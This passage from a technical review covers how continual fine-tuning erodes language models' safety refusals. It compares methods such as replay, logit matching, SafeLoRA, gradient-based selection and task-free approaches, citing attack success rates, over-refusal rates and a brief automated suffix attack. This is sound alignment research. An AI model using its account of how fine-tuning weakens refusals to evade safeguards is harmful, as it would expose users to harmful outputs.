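| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

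Matching logits kept both models close to where they started, as a continual-learning method should. Llama therefore had a low ASR, but Mistral, which was unsafe to begin with, answered almost half of the harmful requests. This dependence on the starting model is probably why DER looked so much better in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, who also matched logits but took them from a model they had just trained for safety.

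Training on safe answers almost eliminated harmful answers on both models, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts, up from about one in eight. Adding logit matching reduced this over-refusal somewhat but raised the ASR. In two of the orders, the researchers also tried a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on Mistral. With both kinds of replay, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while the ASR rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

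The Llama results show a further problem with treating the original model as the standard. Llama initially refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless prompts, and fine-tuning without replay cut this to 11.1%. Fine-tuning therefore removed some excessive caution that a developer might be glad to lose. Matching logits restored both good and bad refusals, because the method doesn't distinguish between them.

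Methods that restrict the weights can also increase over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested SafeLoRA, which projects finished weight updates onto directions associated with safety training. On Llama it reduced the ASR from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on the hard set rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral it didn't reduce the ASR at all at the same setting. They didn't tune the method for each model, so this is a weak test of SafeLoRA. Still, the Llama result makes it more important to measure over-refusal for SafeAnchor, which also uses projection, and Guo and colleagues don't report doing so.

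Preserving a model's refusal direction doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Matching logits left Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original (1 means identical). Training on safe answers rotated it much further, to 0.718, yet that model gave far fewer harmful answers. Fine-tuning without replay rotated it by about the same amount, to 0.737, and made the model less safe. So a developer can't tell from the size of the rotation whether a model has become safer or more dangerous.

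### Erosion without a change of task

The experiments so far all moved the model from one kind of task to another, but safety can also erode when the task stays the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by dividing 5,000 examples from a single Python dataset into three parts and training on them one after another. The ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral, to roughly 70%, and by 22.9 points on Llama, to roughly 29%.

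The control shows that erosion doesn't require a switch between downstream tasks. Boundaries may still have an effect, because the move from safety training to code is itself a switch, and the first part of the dataset comes right after it. The training also still had three stages, each with its own LoRA adapter, and the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

A comparison with the main experiment helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the stages. In two of that experiment's six task orders, code came first, and the model trained on 5,000 examples from this dataset in a single stage. Both versions took 936 training steps in total.

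| 5,000 Python examples | Rise in ASR, Mistral | Rise in ASR, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 7.1 points | 24.6 points |
| Three stages | 17.5 points | 22.9 points |

The number of stages made little difference on Llama, but on Mistral three stages did about ten points more damage than one. The extra restarts could be responsible, since each new stage begins with a fresh adapter and probably a new learning-rate schedule. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't design the control for this comparison, and two single runs aren't enough to tell whether the restarts are the cause. In three repeats of one order in the main experiment, the final ASR without replay had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama, so a ten-point gap is still larger than the usual noise.

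The maths result from Alssum and colleagues also supports this, since plain fine-tuning on one dataset alone brought the ASR to 66.0%. A method that saves its anchor or its examples once, after safety training, can act throughout such a run, whereas SafeAnchor's alarm would check the model only after the run had finished.

### Filtering the training data instead

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a method that saves no safety examples and needs no signal when the task changes. For each batch, the method first drops examples with unusually high or low loss, leaving about 68% of the batch. It then computes the size of each remaining example's gradient and trains only on those closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the original batch. This excludes examples with very large gradients, the most damaging kind.

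The paper tests this on three models, each trained in sequence on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. These figures are ASRs averaged over the checkpoints after each task and over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
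| Matching the aligned model's outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selection by gradient size | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Gradient selection had the lowest ASR on every model, and its task performance was about the same as plain fine-tuning or better, but it took 51% more computation. Part of the benefit probably comes from training on fewer examples, since random selection also helped, accounting for nearly half of the improvement on Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered ASR further, to 13.3% on Llama, but also lowered task performance by one or two points.

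EWC helped a lot on Qwen2.5 and little on the other two models. According to the paper's text, EWC made Llama less safe, but in the table the ASR is slightly lower with EWC (40.2%) than without it (44.2%). It was higher only on HarmBench, a second collection of harmful requests, where the ASR was 31.0% with EWC, 27.8% with plain fine-tuning and 5.0% with gradient selection. Alssum and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also found that EWC protects safety only partially and unreliably, even when every boundary is in the right place.

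Results for other methods differ between studies. O-LoRA, which trains each new task in directions that earlier adapters didn't use, came close to gradient selection on two of the three models above, but in the tests by Guo and colleagues it scored only 48.7, five points better than plain LoRA. Matching the aligned model's outputs did almost nothing in those tests, whereas logit matching worked well for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. This is probably because the version Guo and colleagues tested used no safety examples, so nothing directly held the model's answers to harmful requests in place. However, Learning without Forgetting did well for Alssum and colleagues without safety examples, so the strength of the penalty or the choice of what to match may also matter.

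The paper doesn't measure over-refusal. The researchers put general instructions first in the sequence to make the models refuse less, which suggests they considered over-refusal a problem in the original models.

### Longer sequences and larger models

A sequence of three or four tasks is short for a model that a company might update every month. Guo and colleagues extended theirs to five domains by adding finance and science. SafeAnchor's score fell to 81.6, compared with 24.9 for plain LoRA. SafeAnchor continued to lose close to two points per domain, so it slowed the decline without stopping it. At that rate the score would be about 72 after ten domains, though the alarm might intervene more often as the model drifted further from the original.

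Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated part of their experiment on Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion parameters and is the largest model in these five studies. Its ASR began at only 2.1%. Without replay, the average over six orders rose to 8.5%, and with both kinds of replay it stayed at 2.1%. The effect was in the same direction as on the smaller models, but the erosion was much milder. Different safety training could explain this as easily as size could, since Gemma also refused 79% of the difficult harmless prompts before any fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues expect larger models to be harder to protect, because earlier research found that they tend more strongly to revert to their pre-training behavior.

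Most of the tests also used fixed, direct requests, with another model as the judge. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't have people check the judge's decisions. With 240 harmful requests, one wrong decision changes the ASR by 0.4 points, which hardly affects a gap like 46.7% versus 1.0% but is as large as many of the differences among the safest methods. Attackers who adapt their requests are a bigger concern. Guo and colleagues ran a short automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request. Under this attack, SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of requests, compared with 54.6% for the best alternative and 31.2% for plain LoRA. The attack ran for 20 optimization steps instead of the usual 500, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

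## How do methods without task boundaries work?

Most of the methods in the safety experiments relied on knowing when safety training ended, but task-free methods have to work without that information. Some monitor the data for signs of change, and some update their protection at every training step. Others store a random sample of the whole stream, or add new parts to the network when the data looks unfamiliar. Researchers developed all four approaches on small networks, mostly with images, and none of those early experiments measured anything like refusal. Researchers have recently begun to apply task-free training to language models.

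### Watching the loss

At the end of each task, the standard version of Memory Aware Synapses measures which weights matter. Aljundi and colleagues instead used the loss curve to decide when to measure. A low, steady loss suggests that the network has learned the current data, so it is a good time to identify which weights to preserve, while a rising loss suggests that harder or unfamiliar data has arrived.

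At each step, the system receives a few consecutive examples and does the following:

1. It takes one or more gradient steps on the new examples, a small buffer of old ones and a penalty for changing important weights.
2. It adds the latest losses to a sliding window.
3. If the mean and variance of the window are both below preset thresholds, it measures the importance of each weight and saves the current weights as the anchor. It also records the window's mean $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{old}}$, then stops looking for plateaus.
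4. When the window's mean rises above $\mu_{\text{old}} + \sigma_{\text{old}}$, it starts looking for plateaus again.
5. It updates the buffer, keeping whichever new or stored examples have the highest loss.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{new examples}) + \mathcal{L}(\text{buffer}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\Omega_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ and $\theta^*$ is the anchor from the last plateau.

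With this design, the system doesn't have to detect a task change promptly. In the two-weight model, the loss on task A falls to zero and the system saves the weights $(1, 0)$ as its anchor while task A is still running. When task B begins, the loss jumps to 12.5. By the time the window's mean reflects this jump, training has already moved the weights, but the anchor has been saved. The peak only triggers a search for another plateau, so the system avoids the late-boundary error that damaged EWC in the same example.

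The thresholds can still put the anchor in the wrong place. If they are too loose, the system saves the anchor in the middle of task A, which has the same effect as an early boundary signal. If they are too strict for the ordinary noise in the loss, the system never saves an anchor and the penalty never starts.

The buffer holds up to 100 examples, while replay buffers in reinforcement learning often hold about a million. Training on the buffer makes the gradient less dependent on the last few examples, which may all be pictures of the same face. The system also measures importance on the buffer, because the last few examples would be a poor sample of what the network has learned.

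Frequent saving required another change. The standard method adds each new set of importance scores to the old ones, but with many plateaus the sum would grow until the gradients exploded. Aljundi and colleagues take a running average instead:

$$\Omega_i^{(k)} = \frac{(k-1)\,\Omega_i^{(k-1)} + \Omega_i^{\text{new}}}{k}$$

where $k$ counts the plateaus. The cost is that importance becomes diluted. After ten plateaus, a weight that mattered at only one of them has a tenth of the importance it had when measured. The researchers considered a decay factor that would gradually replace old knowledge, but the running average gave more stable results in their experiments.

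In a simple test, the network had to decide whether points in four dimensions lay inside a sphere, first in one region of the space and then in another. Adding the buffer improved accuracy over both regions together, but only the full method, which includes the penalty, also kept the network from forgetting the first region.

A system that relies on the loss to detect changes will miss one that the network already handles well. Suppose that between tasks A and B, the two-weight model receives the input $(1, 1)$ with the correct answer 1. The weights $(1, 0)$ already give that answer, so the loss stays at zero and the system doesn't measure importance again. It therefore never records that the answer depends on $w_2$ as well as $w_1$. Task B then has much higher losses, so its examples soon fill the buffer. Training moves the weights to $(1, 2.5)$, and the answer for $(1, 1)$ changes from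 1 to 3.5. With a boundary signal after the middle task, Memory Aware Synapses would have measured the importance of $w_2$ and restrained the change.

### Watching the inputs

A system can also look for changes in the inputs themselves. Pfülb and Gepperth (2021), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay*, fit a mixture of $K$ bell curves to the images:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

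Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of curve $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread. An image unlike anything seen so far gets a low probability, and a run of such images indicates a task boundary.

The same mixture also replaces the replay buffer. A simple classifier labels an image based on how much each curve contributes to the image's probability. Run in reverse, the classifier identifies the curves that belong to a given digit, and the system draws artificial images from them to mix with the new data. The system therefore stores no old images, and the time needed to learn a new task doesn't grow with the number of earlier ones.

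The loss and the likelihood of the inputs detect different changes. If a stream of digits switches from "is this even or odd?" to "is this greater than four?", the images look the same, so only the loss rises. A switch to a new handwriting style that the network already classifies well lowers only the likelihood. Pfülb and Gepperth worked with greyscale images of about a thousand pixels, and a mixture model over pixel values can't be applied directly to text.

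### Updating importance at every step

EWC applies Bayes' rule once per task. Zeno and colleagues apply it at every training step, in a method called Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD). What the network believed about its weights after the previous batch becomes the starting point for the next:

$$p(\theta \mid D_n) \propto p(D_n \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_{n-1})$$

where $D_n$ is the data at step $n$. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so BGD represents each weight by a bell curve with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A small $\sigma_i$ means that the data so far has pinned the weight down.

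At each step, BGD draws several random versions of the network, with weights $\theta_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i\sigma_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise. It computes the gradient for each version. If $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient for weight $i$, the new mean is

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}} = \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\bar g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is ordinary gradient descent except that the step size includes the variance $\sigma_i^2$. A weight with half the standard deviation of another moves a quarter as far for the same gradient.

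The standard deviation changes too:

$$\sigma_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma_i\sqrt{1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i h_i\right)^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2 h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the gradient multiplied by $\varepsilon_i$, averaged over the same random versions. When $\sigma$ is small, $h_i$ is approximately $\sigma_i$ times the curvature of the loss for weight $i$. If the loss curves upwards, as it does near a minimum for a weight that matters, $\sigma_i$ shrinks and the weight becomes harder to move. If the loss is flat, $\sigma_i$ stays the same and the weight remains free to change in later learning. If the loss curves downwards, $\sigma_i$ grows.

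The two-weight model shows the effect. Both weights start with mean 0 and variance 0.25, and $\eta = 1$. Ten steps on task A bring $w_1$ to its correct value of 1 and reduce its variance to 0.02. Task A doesn't use $w_2$, so the variance of $w_2$ stays at 0.25. When task B arrives, with no signal that the task has changed, the first step moves $w_1$ by only 0.1 and $w_2$ by 2.5. The model's final output on task A is about 2.2, compared with 4 after plain training and a correct answer of 2.

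The protection depends on how long the model trained on a task. After a single step on task A, $w_1$ is correct but its variance is still almost 0.1, and the final answer on task A is about 2.7. BGD treats each step as new evidence, even when the step repeats earlier examples. A long run on one kind of data therefore protects what the model learned from it more strongly than a short run on another kind. In a model as simple as this one, the variances can also only shrink, so new learning keeps slowing.

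Real networks don't freeze so quickly. Zeno and colleagues trained a network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks like those in the early EWC experiment. Each weight started with a standard deviation of 0.06. After the first task, most weights' standard deviations were still close to 0.06, but a small fraction had fallen far below it, and that fraction grew with each task. This fits the idea that each task relies on only part of the network.

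On the same scrambled digits, BGD performed about as well as Synaptic Intelligence, although only Synaptic Intelligence received the task boundaries. With 20 passes through each task's data instead of 300, Synaptic Intelligence did slightly better. BGD also kept its average accuracy high when the tasks blended into each other gradually.

For comparison on the gradual stream, the researchers adapted online EWC and Memory Aware Synapses to update at every iteration instead of at each task switch. Almost any method can work without task boundaries this way, but most would need too much computation. BGD also needs extra memory and computation, since it stores two numbers per weight and computes several gradients per step.

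Like EWC, BGD did not help with the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, where it scored 19.64%, the same as plain training. Training only the output units for the current labels raised BGD's score to 46.34%, compared with 60.43% for Memory Aware Synapses.

### Storing a random sample of the stream

A replay buffer needs no task boundaries if the rule for filling it treats every example alike. Reservoir sampling is the standard rule. If the buffer has room for $M$ examples, the system stores the first $M$ it receives. When example number $n$ arrives after that, the system draws a random whole number $j$ from 1 to $n$. If $j$ is at most $M$, the new example replaces the one in slot $j$. Otherwise, the system discards it.

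After $n$ examples, each one has had the same chance of still being in the buffer:

$$P(\text{in buffer}) = \frac{M}{n}$$

The new example gets in with exactly this probability. An older example was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$ before the step, and the chance that the new example replaces it is $1/n$. So it survives with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{M}{n}$$

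The rule requires only a count of the examples so far, not the length of the stream or the location of any changes in it.

Reservoir sampling gives every example in the stream an equal chance of being in the buffer, so the share of early data shrinks as the stream grows. Suppose the first 10,000 examples teach one skill and the buffer holds 500. About 50 of the buffered examples will come from that skill after 100,000 examples, and about five after a million. Aljundi and colleagues instead use a buffer of hard examples, which prioritises whatever the network currently gets wrong over whatever is common in the stream.

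Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines a reservoir with logit matching. They designed it to work without task boundaries during training, without task labels at test time, and with a fixed amount of memory. When an example $x$ enters the buffer, DER also stores the logits $z$ that the network produced for it at that moment. Training then minimises

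$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\!\left[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's current logits, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the match, and the average is over the buffer. Learning without Forgetting takes all its targets from one reference model saved at a boundary. DER takes each target from whatever state the network was in when the example arrived.

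Those targets can be stored before the model has finished learning the task. Suppose the two-weight model stores task A's example when the weights are at $(0.5, 0)$. The stored output is 1, although the correct answer is 2. If A's example never returns, training on task B with DER ends at $(0.5, 2.75)$. The model then solves task B but still outputs 1 on task A.

The variant DER++ also stores the correct answer $y$ and adds an ordinary training loss $\ell$ on it:

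$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\!\left[\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right] + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\ell(y, h_\theta(x))\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the answer on task A settles at 1.5, halfway between the stored output and the correct answer. A real buffer contains examples from many stages of training, so the error is usually smaller. Alssum and colleagues avoided this error in their safety experiments by taking the logits from a model that had finished safety training, but that requires knowing when safety training ended.

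### Growing the model

Giving each task its own part of the network prevents much of the forgetting, but someone has to decide when to add a part and which one to use. *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2020) uses a probability calculation to make both decisions. The model consists of experts, each with two networks. A classifier predicts the label $y$, and a density estimator gives the probability of the input $x$ under the data that expert has learned.

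When an example arrives during training, the model computes a score for each of its $K$ experts and for a hypothetical new one:

$$\rho_k \propto \begin{cases} N_k\; p_k(y \mid x)\; p_k(x) & \text{for an existing expert } k \\[4pt] \alpha\; p_0(y \mid x)\; p_0(x) & \text{for a new expert} \end{cases}$$

Here $N_k$ is the amount of data already assigned to expert $k$, $p_k$ is that expert's estimate, and $p_0$ is the estimate of an untrained expert. $\alpha$ sets how readily the model grows and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in DER.

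Suppose two experts have learned from 9,000 and 1,000 examples, and they assign a new example relative probabilities of 1 and 20. Multiplying each expert's example count by its probability gives scores of 9,000 and 20,000. An untrained expert spreads its probability over all possible examples, so it may assign an unusual example a higher relative probability, say 5,000. With $\alpha = 1$, its score is 5,000, and the two existing experts share the example in proportion to their scores. With $\alpha = 10$, its score is 50,000, and the model treats the example as new.

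One example is not enough to train an expert, so the model puts new examples in a short-term memory. When the memory is full, the model stops taking in data, trains a new expert on the stored examples until it converges, and empties the memory. Lee and colleagues call this pause the sleep phase. Training one expert on the whole memory assumes that the stored examples belong together, which is reasonable when neighbouring examples in the stream are similar. If two new kinds of data arrive interleaved, the model trains the same expert on both.

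At test time, every expert makes a prediction, and the model weights the predictions by how well the input fits each expert's data:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p_k(y \mid x)\; \frac{N_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_{j} N_{j}\, p_{j}(x)}$$

Separate density estimators take the place of a router. An ordinary router is a classifier, and training it on a changing stream would make it forget which inputs belong to the older experts. Separate estimators largely avoid this because training a new expert doesn't change the old ones. An old expert can still change if the model assigns it examples that belong to another expert.

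Lee and colleagues also let each new expert use the features of earlier experts, which saves parameters. They block gradients so that training the new expert doesn't change the earlier ones. They tested the model on image classification and image generation. To use this method, a language model would need a way to estimate the probability of each prompt under every expert, and the number of experts has no fixed limit.

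### FiUni

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines change detection with growth in a language model. Its method, FiUni, compares the directions in weight space that matter for different batches of data. It reuses an old adapter if the directions are similar and starts a new one if they aren't.

The directions come from an approximation of the Fisher information. For a given layer, let $x$ be its input and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. FiUni runs a small sample of data through the original pre-trained model and computes two matrices:

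$$\mathcal{A} = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad \mathcal{G} = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

The main directions of $\mathcal{A}$ show which inputs to the layer are most active, and those of $\mathcal{G}$ show which outputs the loss is most sensitive to. FiUni keeps the top $r$ directions of each, as the columns of $V$ and $U$. The similarity of two batches $i$ and $j$ is then

$$s = \frac{1}{2r}\left(\lVert U_i^\top U_j\rVert_F^2 + \lVert V_i^\top V_j\rVert_F^2\right)$$

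which is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all at right angles. ($\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries.)

FiUni finds the stored set of directions most similar to the current batch and compares the similarity with two thresholds:

- Above the upper threshold, it reuses the matching adapter and continues to train it.
- Between the thresholds, it adds a few directions to the matching adapter.
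- Below the lower threshold, it creates a new adapter from the current batch's directions.

It reuses an adapter or creates a new one only when two consecutive batches lead to the same decision, so that a single odd batch doesn't trigger either action. It also waits a set number of steps before expanding or creating another adapter.

The complete model adds all the adapters to the frozen pre-trained weights $W_0$:

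$$W = W_0 + \sum_k U_k R_k V_k^\top$$

Training changes only the small matrices $R_k$. Since every adapter is active on every input, the model needs no task label at test time.

The similarity score reflects recognisable relationships between tasks. With 32 examples from each of 15 text tasks, scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for related tasks and mostly below 0.6 for unrelated ones. When the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, FiUni reused the existing adapter. It also expanded an adapter within a single dataset when the examples varied enough.

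FiUni also detected some changes that a loss-based detector would probably miss. When one stream moved from Amazon reviews to Yahoo Answers questions, and then to news articles, the loss showed no sharp peak, but FiUni created a new adapter both times. FiUni always measures the directions on the original pre-trained model, so the same data produces about the same result later in training, whereas the loss changes as the model learns.

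Han and colleagues tested FiUni on three benchmarks, with streams of 4, 15 and 8 datasets. The table gives the average final performance of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The FiUni figures are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Uses boundaries in training | Four datasets | 15 datasets | Eight varied datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | No | 74.86 | 65.85 | 28.23 |
| O-LoRA | Yes | 69.46 | 66.82 | 28.45 |
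| Plain LoRA with replay | Yes | 76.58 | 73.46 | 33.02 |
| ELLA | Yes | 77.57 | 74.18 | 33.29 |
| FiUni | No | 77.91 | 75.99 | 55.21 |

ELLA encourages related tasks to share parts of their adapters. FiUni scored higher than all the methods that knew the task boundaries. Its lead was small on the first two benchmarks and about 22 points on the third, which includes code, mathematics and meeting summaries. The 22-point lead deserves caution because it comes from a single task order, and on the smaller T5-large model FiUni scored 32.9 on the same benchmark, behind plain LoRA with replay at 34.0. The batches in this benchmark also never mixed two datasets, which makes changes easier to detect than in the other two benchmarks.

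With T5-large on the 15-dataset stream, plain LoRA scored only 4.2, while FiUni scored 68.3. SpaRTA, which uses task boundaries, did slightly better, scoring 70.0 without replay. Han and colleagues suspect that the smaller model ran out of room for new directions.

FiUni trained 3.62 million parameters on this stream and O-LoRA trained 35.39 million, but FiUni's count excludes the fixed directions it also has to store. Checking each batch requires an extra forward and backward pass. All these results come from the method's developers, who have published their code. They report final performance but not backward transfer, and they ran no safety tests.

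### TFGN

*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) claims to prevent forgetting during continual pre-training, which uses far more data than the fine-tuning in the other language-model experiments. The method adds components inside a language model's layers. According to the paper, these components keep the updates from different kinds of text in nearly separate directions, without a replay buffer, task labels or a penalty. The paper doesn't explain how they do this, and Ganguli, who is seeking a patent, shares the mechanism, code and weights only under a non-disclosure agreement.

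The experiments trained models on up to six kinds of text in turn: English prose, Python, mathematics, biomedical abstracts, Chinese and JavaScript. Each phase of TFGN training used a billion tokens. Ganguli measures forgetting by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Backward transfer is the average relative change on earlier domains, so −0.10 means their perplexity rose by 10% on average.

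| Starting point and number of domains | TFGN | Plain training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, random weights, six | −0.083 | −1.170 | −1.005 |
| GPT-2 Medium, pre-trained, six | −0.135 | −0.541 | −0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random weights, three | −0.095 | −0.374 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained, three | −0.007 | No matching run | No matching run |

The most impressive figure, −0.007, has no proper comparison because the only plain-training run at that size started from random weights and used about half as much data per phase. The two GPT-2 rows suggest that a pre-trained model might forget much less than that run did, even without TFGN.

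TFGN also learned much less than plain training, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. On GPT-2 Medium with random weights, training on Python reduced perplexity on Python from 18.1 to 10.8 with TFGN, and from 18.4 to 2.8 without it. The large model with random weights barely learned Python. Its perplexity on Python was 808 just after the Python phase and 962 after mathematics. That increase of 19%, averaged with almost no change on prose, accounts for the −0.095 in the table. Ganguli attributes the weak learning to a first phase that contained only prose and expects a mixed first phase to help, but hasn't tested this.

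The method isn't entirely free of boundaries either. In the version built on pre-trained models, someone has to decide when to end the first phase, during which the original network trains along with the new components. The original network is then frozen, which reduces the large model's trainable parameters from about 9 billion to 470 million. Freezing most of the network probably accounts for some of the protection.

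Each figure comes from a single training run. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can't verify its claims from the published text alone, so they would need access to the mechanism before they could replicate the results. The paper suggests possible uses in safety but states that it claims no alignment results.

### The criterion inside a detector

Korte and colleagues argue that a stream has no tasks until someone divides it. Their argument also applies to change detectors, because a detector divides the stream by a rule that someone wrote in advance.

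| Method | Signal | What the experimenter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Aljundi and colleagues | Mean and variance of recent losses | Two thresholds and the length of the window |
| Gaussian mixture replay | Probability of the inputs | How improbable an input must be to count as new |
| Neural Dirichlet process mixture | How well each expert fits the example | The growth parameter $\alpha$ and the size of the short-term memory |
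| FiUni | Similarity of important directions | Two thresholds and the waiting times |

These choices can change the number of tasks a detector finds. FiUni's lower threshold is 0.6 in the Llama experiments and 0.5 in the T5-large experiments, so a batch whose best match scores 0.55 would start a new adapter with Llama but expand an old one with T5-large. Han and colleagues treat disagreement with the dataset boundaries as a strength, because FiUni is supposed to find the phases that matter for the model. That is plausible when FiUni reuses an adapter for two kinds of product reviews. But this view also makes errors hard to identify, because there is no independent list of correct phases to compare against.

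The objection has limits. Choosing a threshold once is much less work than marking every boundary in a stream, and a fixed rule can run on data that nobody has looked at. The objection also doesn't apply to task-free methods that have no detector, such as Bayesian Gradient Descent and reservoir sampling. Their designers still choose what to protect, but indirectly. Bayesian Gradient Descent protects data according to the number of training steps spent on it, and reservoir sampling according to the data's share of the stream.

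Methods with a detector are difficult to use in practice because their thresholds must be set before the data arrives. For example, with T5-large, FiUni waits 50 steps before another expansion on the four-dataset stream and 200 on the 15-dataset stream. Researchers can adjust such settings to a benchmark they know, but a developer training on next month's data would have to choose them before seeing it.

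## Would methods without task boundaries preserve safety?

Task-free methods do not need task boundaries or task identities, but they still rely on the training stream containing whatever the model should remember. Some also rely on important changes showing up in the loss. Both conditions can fail when a model is trained on a customer's dataset of maths problems. The dataset contains no harmful requests, so the loss can keep falling while the model becomes more willing to answer such requests.

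No published experiment seems to measure refusal while a task-free method trains a language model on an unlabelled or blurred stream. The FiUni and TFGN evaluations included no safety tests, and the safety experiments on language models have used datasets with clean breaks between them. The answer therefore has to be inferred from how the methods work and from results in similar settings.

Results on blurred image benchmarks may overstate how well these methods would preserve safety, because old data keeps coming back in those benchmarks. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* uses a benchmark called Si-Blurry, in which some classes appear in only one task. For the other classes, the benchmark shuffles a set share of the examples across all the tasks, so the network keeps training on them. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019)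 blurs its tasks in a similar way and notes that forgetting is less severe as a result. Refusals are like the classes that appear in only one task, because they appear during safety training but not in a harmless fine-tuning stream.

### What each method would do with a harmless stream

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data with the plateau detector that Aljundi and colleagues designed. When the training loss falls and levels off, the method saves the current weights as an anchor, and a penalty discourages later changes to them. If safety eroded while the loss was falling, the penalty keeps the model near the eroded weights and makes any later repair harder.

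The detector's buffer probably wouldn't help preserve safety. It keeps the examples with the highest loss, and a model that refuses reliably has a low loss on refusals, so the buffer discards refusals early. If safety later began to erode, the loss on refusals would rise and the buffer would keep any it still had, but most or all of them may be gone by then.

Detectors that monitor the inputs have a different weakness. Gaussian mixture replay or FiUni might well detect that a stream has moved from maths to code, but that doesn't show whether refusal has weakened. Safety can also erode while the type of data stays the same, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found when they trained on three parts of a single Python dataset.

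Bayesian Gradient Descent, the method that Zeno and colleagues introduced, doesn't rely on a boundary detector that could fail. It protects important weights by giving them small standard deviations, but these are informative only if the developer used the same method during safety training. A downloaded chat model comes without standard deviations, and assigning the same value to every weight protects refusal no more than any other behavior. The developer could estimate better values from the Fisher information on a set of safety examples, but this requires the safety-trained weights and the examples, the same things a boundary-based method saves.

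Methods that add new parts to the model have the same problems as a separate safety adapter. The neural Dirichlet process mixture would probably give its coding expert most of the weight on a request for ransomware, because the request looks like code. In FiUni, a new adapter can change the output even when the old ones stay the same.

### Five safety examples in a buffer of 500

Reservoir sampling dilutes early data as the stream grows. If a model trains on 10,000 safety examples and then on 1,000,000 others, a buffer of 500 will hold about five of the safety examples. If half the safety data consists of harmless requests that look harmful, as in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, only two or three of the five would be refusals. After ten million other examples, the buffer would more likely than not contain no safety examples.

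This dilution follows from the goal of reservoir sampling, which *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (2022) describes as letting a network train on approximately the distribution of everything it has seen. Safety examples make up 1% of that data here, so they also make up about 1% of the replayed examples.

A network can lose old knowledge even when it stores more examples than that. *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* reports a test on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 1,000 training examples per pair, a tenth of them swapped in from other pairs. A randomly chosen buffer of 500 examples should still have held about 100 from the first pair at the end, but the network scored 0% on that pair. One of the paper's own methods, which chooses examples by their gradients, scored 9.4%. The two methods' average accuracies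 over all five pairs were almost equal, at 29.0% and 29.6%, because random selection did better on the fourth pair.

### The cost of averaging

Even a method that remembers everything in proportion can lose safety. In an invented example, a model has a single weight $w$. The safety loss is $2w^2$, which has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 4. Every later task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 1. The model starts at 0, straight after safety training, and then learns the later tasks one at a time.

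With a fixed anchor, each task minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{4}{2}w^2$$

which gives $w = 0.2$ however many tasks the model learns.

Now suppose the anchor moves to the current weight after every task, while the importance stays at 4. Each task then closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1:

$$w_n = \frac{4w_{n-1} + 1}{5} = 1 - 0.8^n$$

Exact Bayesian learning also moves its anchor, but it adds the importance of each new task to the total. After $n$ tasks, the weight minimises the sum of all the losses so far:

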